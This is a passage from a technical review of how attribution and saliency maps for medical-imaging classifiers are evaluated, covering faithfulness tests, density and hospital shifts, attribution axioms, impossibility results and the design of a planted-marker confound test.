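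The deletion and insertion tests can also contradict each other. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) used both to score six attribution methods on 5,000 small everyday photographs, replacing missing pixels with the average colour. For a standard network, Integrated Gradients ranked first by deletion and last by insertion, and Grad-CAM did the reverse. The correlation between the two published rankings is −0.83 for this network, and −0.89 and −0.71 for the other two networks tested.

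Nielsen and colleagues blame the replaced pixels, but the texture of a map probably matters too. Integrated Gradients tends to mark scattered pixels. Deleting them damages the whole picture, but restoring them to an empty image does not rebuild any recognisable part. A map made of compact patches would instead have an advantage when pixels are restored. The Grad-CAM result has limited relevance to medical papers because Nielsen and colleagues took the map from the network's first convolutional layer instead of the last.

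Their alternative, EvalAttAI, removes nothing. It repeatedly adds a faint copy of the map $a$ to the image and measures how far the network's accuracy falls:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did better than random noise, on the photographs and on three medical datasets of tissue, skin and blood cells. But the score's design favours them. A small step $\varepsilon a$ along a map $a$ changes a network's output by about $\varepsilon\, a \cdot \nabla f$. For maps of the same size, this change is largest when $a$ points along the gradient. So EvalAttAI mostly measures how closely a map resembles the gradient, rather than how well it shows each pixel's contribution.

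### What to put in the gap

ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, fills each gap with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, so the image has fewer artificial edges. Jaheen uses it to remove between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels and compares two orders of removal. If $s$ is the classifier's calibrated score, and $x^{\text{top}}_q$ and $x^{\text{bottom}}_q$ are the images without the most and least important share $q$ of pixels, the symmetric relevance gain is

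$$\mathrm{SRG} = \operatorname*{mean}_q \big[s(x^{\text{bottom}}_q) - s(x^{\text{top}}_q)\big].$$

An uninformative map scores about 0. Both images contain the same number of interpolated pixels, so part of the effect of tampering cancels out.

The effect of interpolation may not cancel completely. Interpolation hardly changes smooth tissue but erases fine detail, so a map that ranked the most detailed areas first could score above 0 without reflecting anything the classifier had learned. In Jaheen's study, the gain was positive for 94 to 99% of the mammograms, which suggests the test is fairly easy to pass.

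*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, by Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), compares several ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. Their transformer classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or used attention masking, which leaves them out of the transformer's calculations. The table gives deletion scores, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights across layers with gradients.

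| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

When patches were blacked out, a random order did almost as well as the best maps. The black value was far outside the range of the test scans, and the network's confidence apparently collapsed after a few patches were blacked out, regardless of which ones. A network that gave each of the three diagnoses equal confidence throughout would score 0.33. With attention masking, the best maps did clearly better than a random order.

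In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the gap to random depended strongly on the replacement, but Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout ranked in the top two every time, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. Poolpol and colleagues nevertheless say that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. Their paper also gives two different attention-masking scores for another method, GMAR (0.412 and 0.445), so small differences deserve caution.

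Poolpol and colleagues also warn that comparing Grad-CAM with a plain attention map can be unfair, because Grad-CAM explains one diagnosis while the attention map is the same for all three. When they averaged Grad-CAM over the three diagnoses to make the comparison fairer, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention. Grad-CAM's original lead over attention therefore came from being specific to one diagnosis.

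### Combining or choosing among scores

Researchers may average several scores because each has its own weaknesses. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ranked 11 methods by six scores on ImageNet photographs and ten datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. SmoothGrad ranked first for a convolutional network but near the bottom for a transformer, for which Grad-CAM was best. Occlusion was best for CLIP, which has the same design as the transformer but was trained to match pictures with captions.

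These overall ranks don't show how little the methods sometimes differed. For the convolutional network on CT images, the methods' average ranks ran from 4.8 to 7.8, while random ordering would give each an average of 6. Two methods that had done badly on photographs tied for first on these images.

Two of the six scores supposedly measure localisation but use no lesion masks. They are a form of insertion test that starts from a blurred image, restores the highest-ranked regions, and records how well the network recovers. For the convolutional network, occlusion scored 0.624 on them but only 0.248 on ordinary insertion. Kowsar and colleagues interpret this difference as a disagreement between localisation and faithfulness, but it may only reflect different ways of restoring an image.

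*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) tests seven scores for eight attribution methods on brain MRI from UK Biobank and ADNI, an Alzheimer's disease research archive. It compares the scores with three kinds of clinical evidence: differences in tissue volume at each point in the brain, the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' judgements. Many common scores had a negligible correlation with this evidence, and scores often depended more on the network's architecture than on the quality of the map.

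The one score that did well throughout measures how similar the maps remain when researchers retrain the network from a different random start. The paper calls this robustness, a word Kowsar and colleagues use for stability under slight image noise. But an edge filter gives identical maps after every retraining because it does not use the network. XRAI was the most stable method under retraining in the chest X-ray study, yet it failed the randomised-weights test. Stability is therefore informative only for a method that already depends on what the network learned. Agreement with anatomy is also limited as evidence, because it supports localisation but not faithfulness.

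### Models that answer questions about a film

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image in words, sometimes with a heatmap of its attention. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested such heatmaps on chest X-rays in three ways, with two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers for comparison.

The first test measured how much the attention of MedGemma, a medical model, overlapped a radiologist's box on 637 films. The overlap was 0.037 for the original box, 0.042 when the box was shifted, 0.048 when it was given a random size, and 0.052 when it was moved far away. Shifting the box is a useful control because a high score that merely reflected the box's size would stay high after the shift.

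Sadanandan and Behzadan had experts' masks for 643 other films. None of the vision-language models' maps had more than 22% of its importance inside the mask, but Grad-CAM on one of the classifiers had only 21%. The researchers also compared each map with shuffled versions of it and reported larger gains for the classifiers. But in average precision over pixels, a fine-tuned MedGemma's attention gained 0.107, compared with 0.074 for the same classifier.

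In the third test, which used occlusion, the researchers covered each of 256 image patches with grey, recorded how much the answer's margin fell, and correlated these changes with the attention map. The correlation was −0.10 for the original MedGemma and −0.05 and −0.17 for two fine-tuned versions. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had the highest correlation, +0.14, but its answers were the same without the image 99.1% of the time, so its attention map could hardly have shown what they were based on.

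Covering one patch at a time can also miss evidence that is spread out. If ten patches show signs of disease, hiding any one of them may not change the model's output, and a map that marked all ten would then score badly.

### Which findings hold under another score?

Attention remained a poor guide to what changes the answer in further tests. On a second set of chest X-rays, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions changed from negative to between +0.05 and +0.06, so the negative sign was specific to the first dataset. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried five other attribution methods and counted changes in either direction. In all of these comparisons, no MedGemma map had a correlation above 0.07 with the effect of hiding patches, which is too weak to be useful.

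Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the best scores on breast MRI for insertion as well as deletion. With attention masking, they scored 0.637 and 0.621 on insertion, compared with 0.505 for a random order. So the two tests can give consistent results, although they didn't in EvalAttAI. However, these scores come from a single network with an accuracy of 0.57, and Kowsar and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the same methods to score best on a different network.

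High overlap between a map and the anatomy is weak evidence that the network relies on that anatomy. Han and Kim repeated their test on children's heart videos with the convolutional network. Overlap was 4.71 times chance, compared with 4.20 in adults, which suggested that the network relied more on the anatomy in children. But replacing the ventricle changed the network's estimate only 3.4 times as much as replacing the control region, compared with 6.0 times in adults.

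## Does a map's quality hold across lesions, tissues and hospitals?

Map quality may also differ between groups other than the children and adults in Han and Kim's test. In 2022, researchers compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten findings in chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the mask. Three others outlined it again and marked its most representative point, which gave a human score for comparison.

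Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but on average its peak landed on the finding 29% less often than the radiologists' point did, and its IoU was 24% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its peak landed on the finding 66% less often and its IoU was 76% lower. The gap was also larger for smaller findings and those with more complex outlines. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM had more than twice the radiologists' IoU, perhaps because people disagree about where the consolidation ends.

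Chance overlap and Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explain part of the effect of lesion size. When a 14 by 14 grid is stretched over a film 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 140 pixels across.

The networks detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.97, but the peak of the map landed on the device only 36% of the time. The networks may have recognised the devices from something nearby, or Grad-CAM may have missed thin objects that the networks did use. The researchers said they could not tell whether the models or the attribution methods caused poor localisation.

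### Cancers in dense breasts

A map can get worse in one group of patients because the images differ, for example if the lesions are fainter. The model may also rely on different evidence in that group, in which case a faithful map should change. Or the attribution method may fail on some kind of feature that the model still uses just as much. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can fail on air, which appears dark.

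Jaheen tried to separate these causes in a mammography audit, available as a preprint. Dense breasts contain a lot of fibrous and glandular tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, and can hide them. The audit used 1,345 views of breasts with cancer, from 751 patients. Each view shows one breast from above or from the side. Radiologists had graded density in four categories, and Jaheen counted the upper two as dense, which gave 632 dense views and 713 others.

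Jaheen trained three convolutional architectures to tell malignant lesions from benign ones and explained each view using networks that had not been trained on that patient's images. Grad-CAM's peak fell on the cancer in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of other views. Chance doesn't explain the lower rate, since a random peak would hit the cancer slightly more often in dense breasts. The classifiers also performed worse on dense breasts, with an average AUC of 0.755 compared with 0.820 on the others.

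The table gives the gaps, dense minus non-dense, before and after adjustment for case mix. Energy lift compares importance per pixel inside and outside the lesion, in bits.

| Method | Energy lift, crude | Energy lift, adjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, crude | Hits per 100, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −10.4 | −3.7 |
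| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −12.7 | −6.8 |

Before adjustment, then, the lesion-to-background ratio in Grad-CAM maps was 45% lower in dense breasts.

### How case mix produces a gap

The dense breasts contained different cancers. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of their lesions and 31.8% of the lesions in other breasts. Most of the rest were masses, or solid lumps. Write $p_t$ for the share of lesions of type $t$ and $\mu_t$ for the average score of their maps, with $D$ for dense and $N$ for non-dense. The crude gap then splits into two parts:

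$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{\sum_t (p_t^D - p_t^N)\,\mu_t^N}_{\text{different lesions}} + \underbrace{\sum_t p_t^D\,(\mu_t^D - \mu_t^N)}_{\text{worse maps of the same lesions}}$$

Maps of calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than maps of masses. Even if density did not affect either type of map, the extra calcifications in dense breasts would lower the average there by about $0.269 \times 1.81 \approx 0.49$ bits.

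Jaheen adjusted for several such differences at once with a regression:

$$\text{score} = \theta d + \beta_1 c_1 + \dots + \beta_m c_m + \text{constant}$$

Here $d$ is 1 for a dense breast and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the adjusted gap. The factors $c_1, \dots, c_m$ are lesion type, lesion area, breast area, viewing angle, the presence of several lesions, an ill-defined edge, and whether the file stored the image flipped left to right, which can indicate the scanner or hospital. The adjustment removed 81% of the gap in energy lift for Grad-CAM, all of it for Integrated Gradients, and about half for occlusion. It also removed roughly half of the gap in hits for every method. Lesion type accounted for most of the change in the energy lift gap.

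Only occlusion kept a statistically significant gap in energy lift (p = 0.040), and that result is fragile. It came mainly from EfficientNet, one of the three designs, where the gap was −1.19 bits, compared with −0.07 and −0.52 for the other two. The regression also assumed that each factor affects all three attribution methods equally. When Jaheen let the effects differ, the regression fitted the data better and the gaps became −0.17, −0.19 and −0.24 bits, none significant. If calcifications hurt occlusion more than Integrated Gradients, a shared correction would be too small for occlusion and too large for Integrated Gradients, which matches the pattern in the table.

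The maps may still be better for some lesions than for others, despite the lack of significance. Among masses alone, Grad-CAM peaks missed 12 more cancers per 100 in dense breasts (95% interval 3 to 19). Jaheen added that analysis after the main one, so it needs repeating on new data.

### When adjustment removes too much

Adjusting for lesion type is right if dense breasts contain more calcifications for reasons unrelated to how visible the lesions are. But density may also change the mix of lesions in the dataset by hiding some of them. Suppose 100 cancers in dense breasts consist of 50 masses and 50 calcifications, and radiologists overlook 20 of the masses because dense tissue hides them. A dataset of detected lesions then contains 30 masses and 50 calcifications, so the share of calcifications rises from 50% to 62.5%. Adjusting for lesion type would treat this shift as a nuisance unrelated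 to density, although density caused it.

Jaheen therefore ran a second regression that adjusted only for the factors that density is unlikely to influence: breast area, viewing angle and the flipped-image marker. Grad-CAM's gap was then −0.51 bits (a 30% lower lesion-to-background ratio), compared with −0.15 bits (10% lower) with the full adjustment.

The data cannot show which figure is the fairer comparison, because nobody knows how many masses the radiologists overlooked. The two adjusted figures also have limited use for a patient with dense breasts, because her map comes from the lesion she has. The crude gap describes the maps that her group as a whole receives.

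### Images, classifier or attribution method?

The audit included tests that bear on each possible cause:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The images differ | Conspicuity map, computed without a classifier | The conspicuity map gets worse by as much as the attribution map |
| The model relies on different evidence | Lesion-reliance test, which fills in the lesion | Filling in the lesion changes the output less in one group |
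| The attribution method fails on some features | Faithfulness test in each group, and a second method on the same network | Removing the marked pixels has less effect although the model still relies on the lesion, or the methods disagree |

Jaheen made the conspicuity map by blurring each mammogram slightly, at 1 mm, and heavily, at 8 mm, then subtracting the heavy blur from the slight one. This leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. The map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there were less salient. All three attribution methods had larger crude gaps, but after correction for multiple tests the excess was significant only for occlusion. The evidence that scores for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients fell more than the conspicuity map's score is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

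Grad-CAM maps from randomised networks showed no density gap, and neither did Integrated Gradients maps in the one design where they were tested. The gap therefore depends on what the classifiers learned. But this control cannot show whether the classifier or the attribution method causes the gap, because a method that fails on some learned feature would also show no gap once randomisation removes that feature.

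In the lesion-reliance test, a program filled in the lesion from the tissue around it, recorded the drop in the malignancy score, and subtracted the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The difference was 0.34 smaller in dense breasts on the log-odds scale, and 0.24 smaller after adjustment for case mix. The classifiers apparently relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, so a faithful map should mark it less there. However, because the fill comes from the patient's own tissue, a white mass in white tissue may be replaced by a patch that still looks like a mass. The score may then stay high even though the classifier had been using the lesion.

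Jaheen found no significant difference in faithfulness between dense and non-dense breasts after adjustment. The gaps were also similar for all three attribution methods when the regression allowed their effects to differ. Together, these results make fainter lesions and lower reliance a more likely explanation than a failure of one attribution method.

These results all come from one set of digitised film mammograms, while most hospitals now record mammograms digitally. Every view contained a lesion that a radiologist had already found, so the audit does not show how maps perform in screening, where dense tissue may hide a cancer completely. When Jaheen retrained the networks from different random starting points, Grad-CAM's adjusted gap varied about as much as it did between designs.

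### The same networks at three hospitals

A move to another hospital can change the patients, machines and labels all at once. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), also a preprint, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a convolutional network and a transformer on chest films from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both networks on held-out NIH films and on films from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam. The NIH archive also supplied the negative films for DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 classifier.

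Each combination of a film and a possible finding counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per network. About 86% come from the training hospital. Another 5,760 come from Stanford and 36,000 from Hanoi.

Other radiologists marked the most representative point of each of 520 findings on the Stanford films, and 88.8% of these points fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer.

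Over all annotated findings, the convolutional network's hit rate was 49% at NIH, 54% at Stanford and 33% in Hanoi. The hospitals can't be compared directly on these rates, because the findings differ and the Stanford annotations are outlines while the others are boxes. The peak of the network's map fell in the right box for 96% of enlarged hearts at NIH but for 5% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi. An enlarged heart covers a large central area, whereas pleural thickening appears as a thin strip at the edge of the lung.

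Most films have no outline or box, so Chapagai and colleagues needed a score that works without one. They used anatomical enrichment. Let $R$ be the chest region, which a separate program draws around the lungs and heart, let $\Omega$ be the whole image, and let $L(u)$ be the map's positive score at pixel $u$. Then

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} L(u)\,\big/\sum_{u \in \Omega} L(u)}{|R|/|\Omega|}.$$

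If the chest covers half the image and receives 80% of the importance, $E$ is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, compared with 1 for a uniform map. Dividing by the chest's share of the image adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. Enrichment is still a rough test of plausibility. A map that marks a hospital tag in the corner would score low, but one that marks a chest tube would score as well as one that marks the disease beside it.

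### Grad-CAM on transformers

In Chapagai and colleagues' study, median enrichment for findings that the convolutional network flagged as present was 1.55 to 1.67 at all three sites. For the transformer it was 0.98 to 1.21, so its Grad-CAM maps were close to uniform. The transformer was nearly as accurate as the convolutional network, so it probably did not rely on all parts of the image equally.

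On the transformer, the enrichment scores of LIME and SHAP correlated moderately with each other (0.51 to 0.62) but very weakly with Grad-CAM's (0.08 to 0.22). This suggests that Grad-CAM fails on this architecture, although LIME and SHAP could share an error because both disturb or replace parts of the film.

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) similarly reports that three transformers put 33 to 42% of their Grad-CAM importance in the outer 10% of the image, while convolutional networks put less than 4% there. If the outer 10% means a frame one-tenth of the image wide on each side, it covers 36% of the area, so the transformers' maps were also nearly uniform from centre to edge. The tumours covered 1.6% of the image on average, and the best combination of network and attribution method hit them only 25.5% of the time.

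An attribution map that assigns importance outside the tumour can also be faithful. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points to a brain-tumour dataset where earlier researchers predicted the tumour type from information outside the tumour.

### When an average stays the same

Case mix created much of the apparent gap in mammography, but in the chest films it hid a gap between NIH and Stanford. For five of the six findings with enough flags to compare, the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford. For enlarged hearts, the median enrichment was 1.94 at NIH and 1.71 at Stanford. Across all flags, the medians were nearly equal, at 1.60 and 1.59.

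Differences in the mix of findings between hospitals can hide such a fall. More than a fifth of the NIH flags were for infiltration, a loose term for hazy shadows, and their median enrichment was only 1.44. The Stanford labels do not include infiltration, so those flags lowered only the NIH figure.

Consistent maps also don't guarantee consistent performance. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) compared maps between ethnic groups in screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The maps were fairly consistent across groups, but the model's performance was not, and the two measures had no significant association. A consistency score measures only how similar the maps are to one another, so it would be high even if they missed the lesions in the same way in every group.

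### Can a map warn of an error?

Between 47 and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital. If errors came with implausible maps, software could use enrichment to warn a radiologist without knowing the true diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues compared it with the network's own confidence, measured by the margin between the output $p$ and the threshold $t$ for reporting a finding:

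$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The table gives the AUC for detecting errors, here the probability that a correct flag scores higher than a wrong one. The last column shows the change from adding enrichment to a detector that already uses the margin and the agreement between a film and its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted this detector on half of the NIH test patients.

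| Network and site | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Confidence was a modest warning sign of errors, and enrichment added almost nothing to it. For a detector calibrated at the training hospital, the 95% intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. When Chapagai and colleagues refit the detector with labels from each new hospital, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.02 to 0.05 in three cases. It still did not significantly improve the detection of wrong flags.

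The maps were not simply insensitive to the networks, since both architectures passed the randomised-weights test. The convolutional network's design suggests another reason. It averages its last feature maps over the image and then applies a linear layer. If $M_c(u)$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps at cell $u$, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, and there are $n$ cells, the score for finding $c$ is

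$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_u M_c(u),$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. The map therefore spreads out over the image the same evidence that the score adds up. Enrichment could still have helped, because it measures where the evidence lies and not how much there is. But a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, just as it does when the network is right.

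### Why the relation reversed

At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's flags were more often right when their maps were more concentrated. The detector still applied the NIH rule there, and its AUC fell from 0.669 without enrichment to 0.646 with it.

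The change was less symmetrical than "reversal" implies. Enrichment alone was barely distinguishable from chance at NIH but clearly informative in Hanoi. But LIME and SHAP scores moved in the same direction as Grad-CAM's between the two sites, so Grad-CAM is not the cause.

Case mix probably explains much of the difference. Within single findings, the typical AUC of enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so hardly any of the difference remained. In Hanoi, the convolutional network flagged infiltration 195 times, with a median enrichment of 1.33, but only 58 films showed it, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong. It flagged an enlarged heart 179 times, with a median enrichment of 1.94, and 309 films had one. If most of the heart flags were right, enrichment would appear to detect errors there when it was mainly separating enlarged hearts from infiltration.

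Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, while five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label. Some of the network's apparent false positives at NIH may have been real findings that the labels missed. Their maps would look like maps of disease, which would make concentrated maps seem less trustworthy at NIH than they are. The Hanoi films were also all taken from back to front, while 38% of the NIH test films were taken from front to back.

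Chapagai and colleagues did not fill in lesions or compare the attribution maps with a conspicuity map. So nobody yet knows whether the attribution maps for enlarged hearts at Stanford spread out because the films looked different or because the network had begun to rely on something outside the chest.

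## How would one build a confound test for a clinical model?

A confound test changes one thing at a time, unlike a comparison between hospitals. The developer plants a confounder, trains some networks for which it helps predict the label and others for which it doesn't, and compares their attribution maps. Before training these networks, the developer can rule out some attribution methods mathematically.

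### What the axioms rule out

The table lists requirements that researchers have proposed as axioms. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed input invariance in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, and Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the others.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it rules out | Why false alarms on noise remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If an image and its baseline differ in one pixel and give different outputs, that pixel gets a non-zero score | Maps that go blank where the output has levelled off | A network that subtracts noise depends on the noise pixels, so they have to score |
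| Sensitivity (b) | A pixel that never affects the output scores zero | Highlights on pixels the network ignores | Trained networks rarely ignore a pixel completely |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output minus the baseline's output | Maps whose total has no relation to the output | It fixes the total but not where the importance goes |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every image get the same map | Scores that depend on how a network arranges its calculation | Both networks can get the same false alarm |
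| Input invariance | A change to the images that the network fully cancels leaves the map unchanged | Maps that show a constant offset or a fixed pattern | Noise varies from film to film |

The plain gradient, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation violate sensitivity (a). LRP violates implementation invariance because its rules for distributing relevance can give different results when two networks reach the same output through different intermediate steps. Implementation invariance doesn't guarantee stable maps after retraining, since a retrained network almost never computes exactly the same function.

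Integrated Gradients satisfies the first four axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path from the baseline to the image, it is the only one that always treats interchangeable pixels alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the method still depends on assumptions despite such proofs, because the proofs fix the type of method and the path in advance.

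Kindermans and colleagues tested input invariance with a network that classified handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate, so the predictions and gradients stayed the same. Gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet maps also stayed the same, but LRP maps changed. Integrated Gradients maps changed when the baseline was zero, but not when it was the darkest value in the images.

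They then added a checkerboard to every image and let the network cancel it in the same way. The checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with every baseline they tried. A scanner's fixed shading pattern could likewise appear in a clinical model's maps, even if it had no effect on any diagnosis. Adding the pattern to the baseline would fix this, but the developer would have to know about it.

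A method can satisfy all five axioms and still assign importance to noise. In the earlier two-pixel example, $f(x) = x_1 - 0.8x_2$, Integrated Gradients gave the lung patch 1.5 and the strip of air −0.8. If software adds 10 to both pixels and the network compensates, the scores become 11.5 and −8.8 with a baseline of zero. Adding 10 to the baseline as well restores the original scores, so the method satisfies input invariance. However, it still gives the strip more than half as much importance as the patch.

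### What a map cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what anyone can infer from a map. One of their examples is whether a classifier depends on a watermark on an X-ray. Their main theorem has three premises:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
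- The question is how the output responds when a pixel changes within some range around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
- The possible networks include ones with the behaviour in question inside the range and simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

Suppose a reader uses the map to decide whether the network responds to such a change. Taking sensitivity and specificity in their usual diagnostic sense, and in the worst case over all the possible networks,

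$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss does equally well.

Three models that take a marker's brightness as input show how this can happen. The marker has a brightness of 1, and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs 0.8 for any brightness above 0.5 and falls to 0 at a brightness of 0. Model B outputs 0.8 times the brightness. Model C always outputs 0.8. Under completeness, the marker must score 0.8 in both A and B, although only B responds to a small change in its brightness. A and C behave identically near the marker's actual brightness, but the marker's score in C is 0.

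The theorem concerns guarantees over a broad class of networks, and training may produce only some of them, so some maps may still be useful. It does not apply to linear models, and the plain gradient is correct for sufficiently small changes to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. But these tests concerned single pixels changed by up to 10% of their range, so they provide little evidence about whether a map can reveal a network's reliance on a marker of several hundred pixels.

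The recommended approach is to define the question precisely and then run the network on altered images. For a 10-pixel watermark, an estimated 20,000 runs would detect a dependence over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. Checking whether a marker's presence matters takes only two runs per film, with and without it.

Integrated Gradients can also measure how much a marker changes the model's output if the baseline is the same film with the marker painted out. Every pixel outside the marker then scores zero, and the scores of the marker's pixels add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. But the developer could get that total without a map by subtracting one output from the other, and would need to suspect the marker already to choose this baseline.

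### Choosing the films

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an attribution method would reveal that a pneumonia classifier relies on a lettered film marker. The films with and without pneumonia should come from the same hospitals and machines, because otherwise the networks may learn a shortcut already in the data before they learn to use the planted marker.

Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, offer three ways to check:

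- Remove the organ in question from the images. The network's AUC should fall to about 0.5.
- Train and test on patches of background or noise from the scans. The AUC should again be about 0.5.
- Test with more or less of the surrounding anatomy visible. Performance should not change.

They tried these on a network that detected pancreatic cancer on CT. The 82 normal scans came from one public archive and had been made on Philips and Siemens machines. The 82 cancer scans came from another archive and from General Electric machines. To make noise images, they subtracted neighbouring slices to remove most of the anatomy, then averaged small uniform patches of what remained. They trained a separate network on each version of the scans:

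| Scans used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Pancreas only | 0.82 |
| Whole scan | 0.95 |
| Whole scan with the pancreas removed | 0.97 |
| Noise images | 0.98 |

The network that saw only the pancreas did worst, and the system failed all three tests. The network trained on whole scans did about as well when the pancreas was missing, so its accuracy did not depend on seeing the organ. The noise-image result shows that noise alone could separate the two archives, but the whole-scan network did significantly worse on those images, so it may have relied on some other difference.

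Mahmood and colleagues had only 17 patients in their held-out test set, although they repeated the training five times with different splits of the data. They also replaced the pancreas with zeros, which leaves a hole in the shape of the organ. The tests don't identify the shortcut. Even so, a developer whose images fail them should find better images before planting a marker.

### Training under three regimes

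The developer makes three versions of the same training films, following the design of the watermark experiment. In the tied version, 80% of the films with pneumonia and 20% of the healthy ones carry the marker. In the balanced version, half of each group carries it. The third version has no markers. If the two groups are equally large, the tied and balanced versions contain the same number of markers and differ only in whether the marker predicts pneumonia. The marker should lie over plain background, where it covers no anatomy.

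Each regime needs several networks trained from different random seeds. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when two features carry much the same information, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. If the features are interchangeable, retraining can reverse the order up to half the time. Their preprint mostly concerns tabular data rather than images, but a marker tied to pneumonia also duplicates some of the information in the lungs. They suggest at least five models to detect unstable rankings and 25 or more to average them out. Ten per regime, with the same ten seeds in all three, would be a reasonable start.

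The developer then makes two copies of every test film, one with the marker and one without, and runs every network on both. The developer should compute all the attribution maps for the same output, the pneumonia score.

### Checking the predictions before the maps

A network trained on tied films may still ignore the marker. For each film, the developer should calculate the change in log odds when the marker is present,

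$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{marked}}}{1-p_{\text{marked}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{unmarked}}}{1-p_{\text{unmarked}}},$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of pneumonia. With the 80 and 20% split, a marker makes pneumonia four times as likely relative to health, and its absence makes it four times less likely. An ideal classifier that had learned the tied data would therefore show a change of $\log 16 \approx 2.77$, as long as the marker is otherwise unrelated to what the lungs look like. For the balanced data the ideal change is 0.

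A developer might count a network as using the marker if its average change exceeds 1.4, about half the ideal, and as ignoring the marker if its average absolute change stays below 0.2. The second threshold uses absolute change because increases on some films could cancel decreases on others. The spurious score from the tag experiments is a useful second check because it measures how often the marker changes the diagnosis.

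Some balanced networks may fail this check, for instance because they use the marker as a suppressor. The developer should report these networks separately and not count their highlights as false alarms.

### Separating learning from visibility

The map score can be the marker's relative importance, as in the watermark experiment, where 1 is average. Write $R$ for its average over the test films and networks. Two differences matter:

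$$\text{learned-cue effect} = R_{\text{tied, marked}} - R_{\text{balanced, marked}}$$

$$\text{visibility effect} = R_{\text{balanced, marked}} - R_{\text{balanced, unmarked}}$$

The learned-cue effect measures how much more importance the marker gets when a network has learned that the marker predicts pneumonia. The visibility effect measures how much importance the marker gains just by being on the film. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

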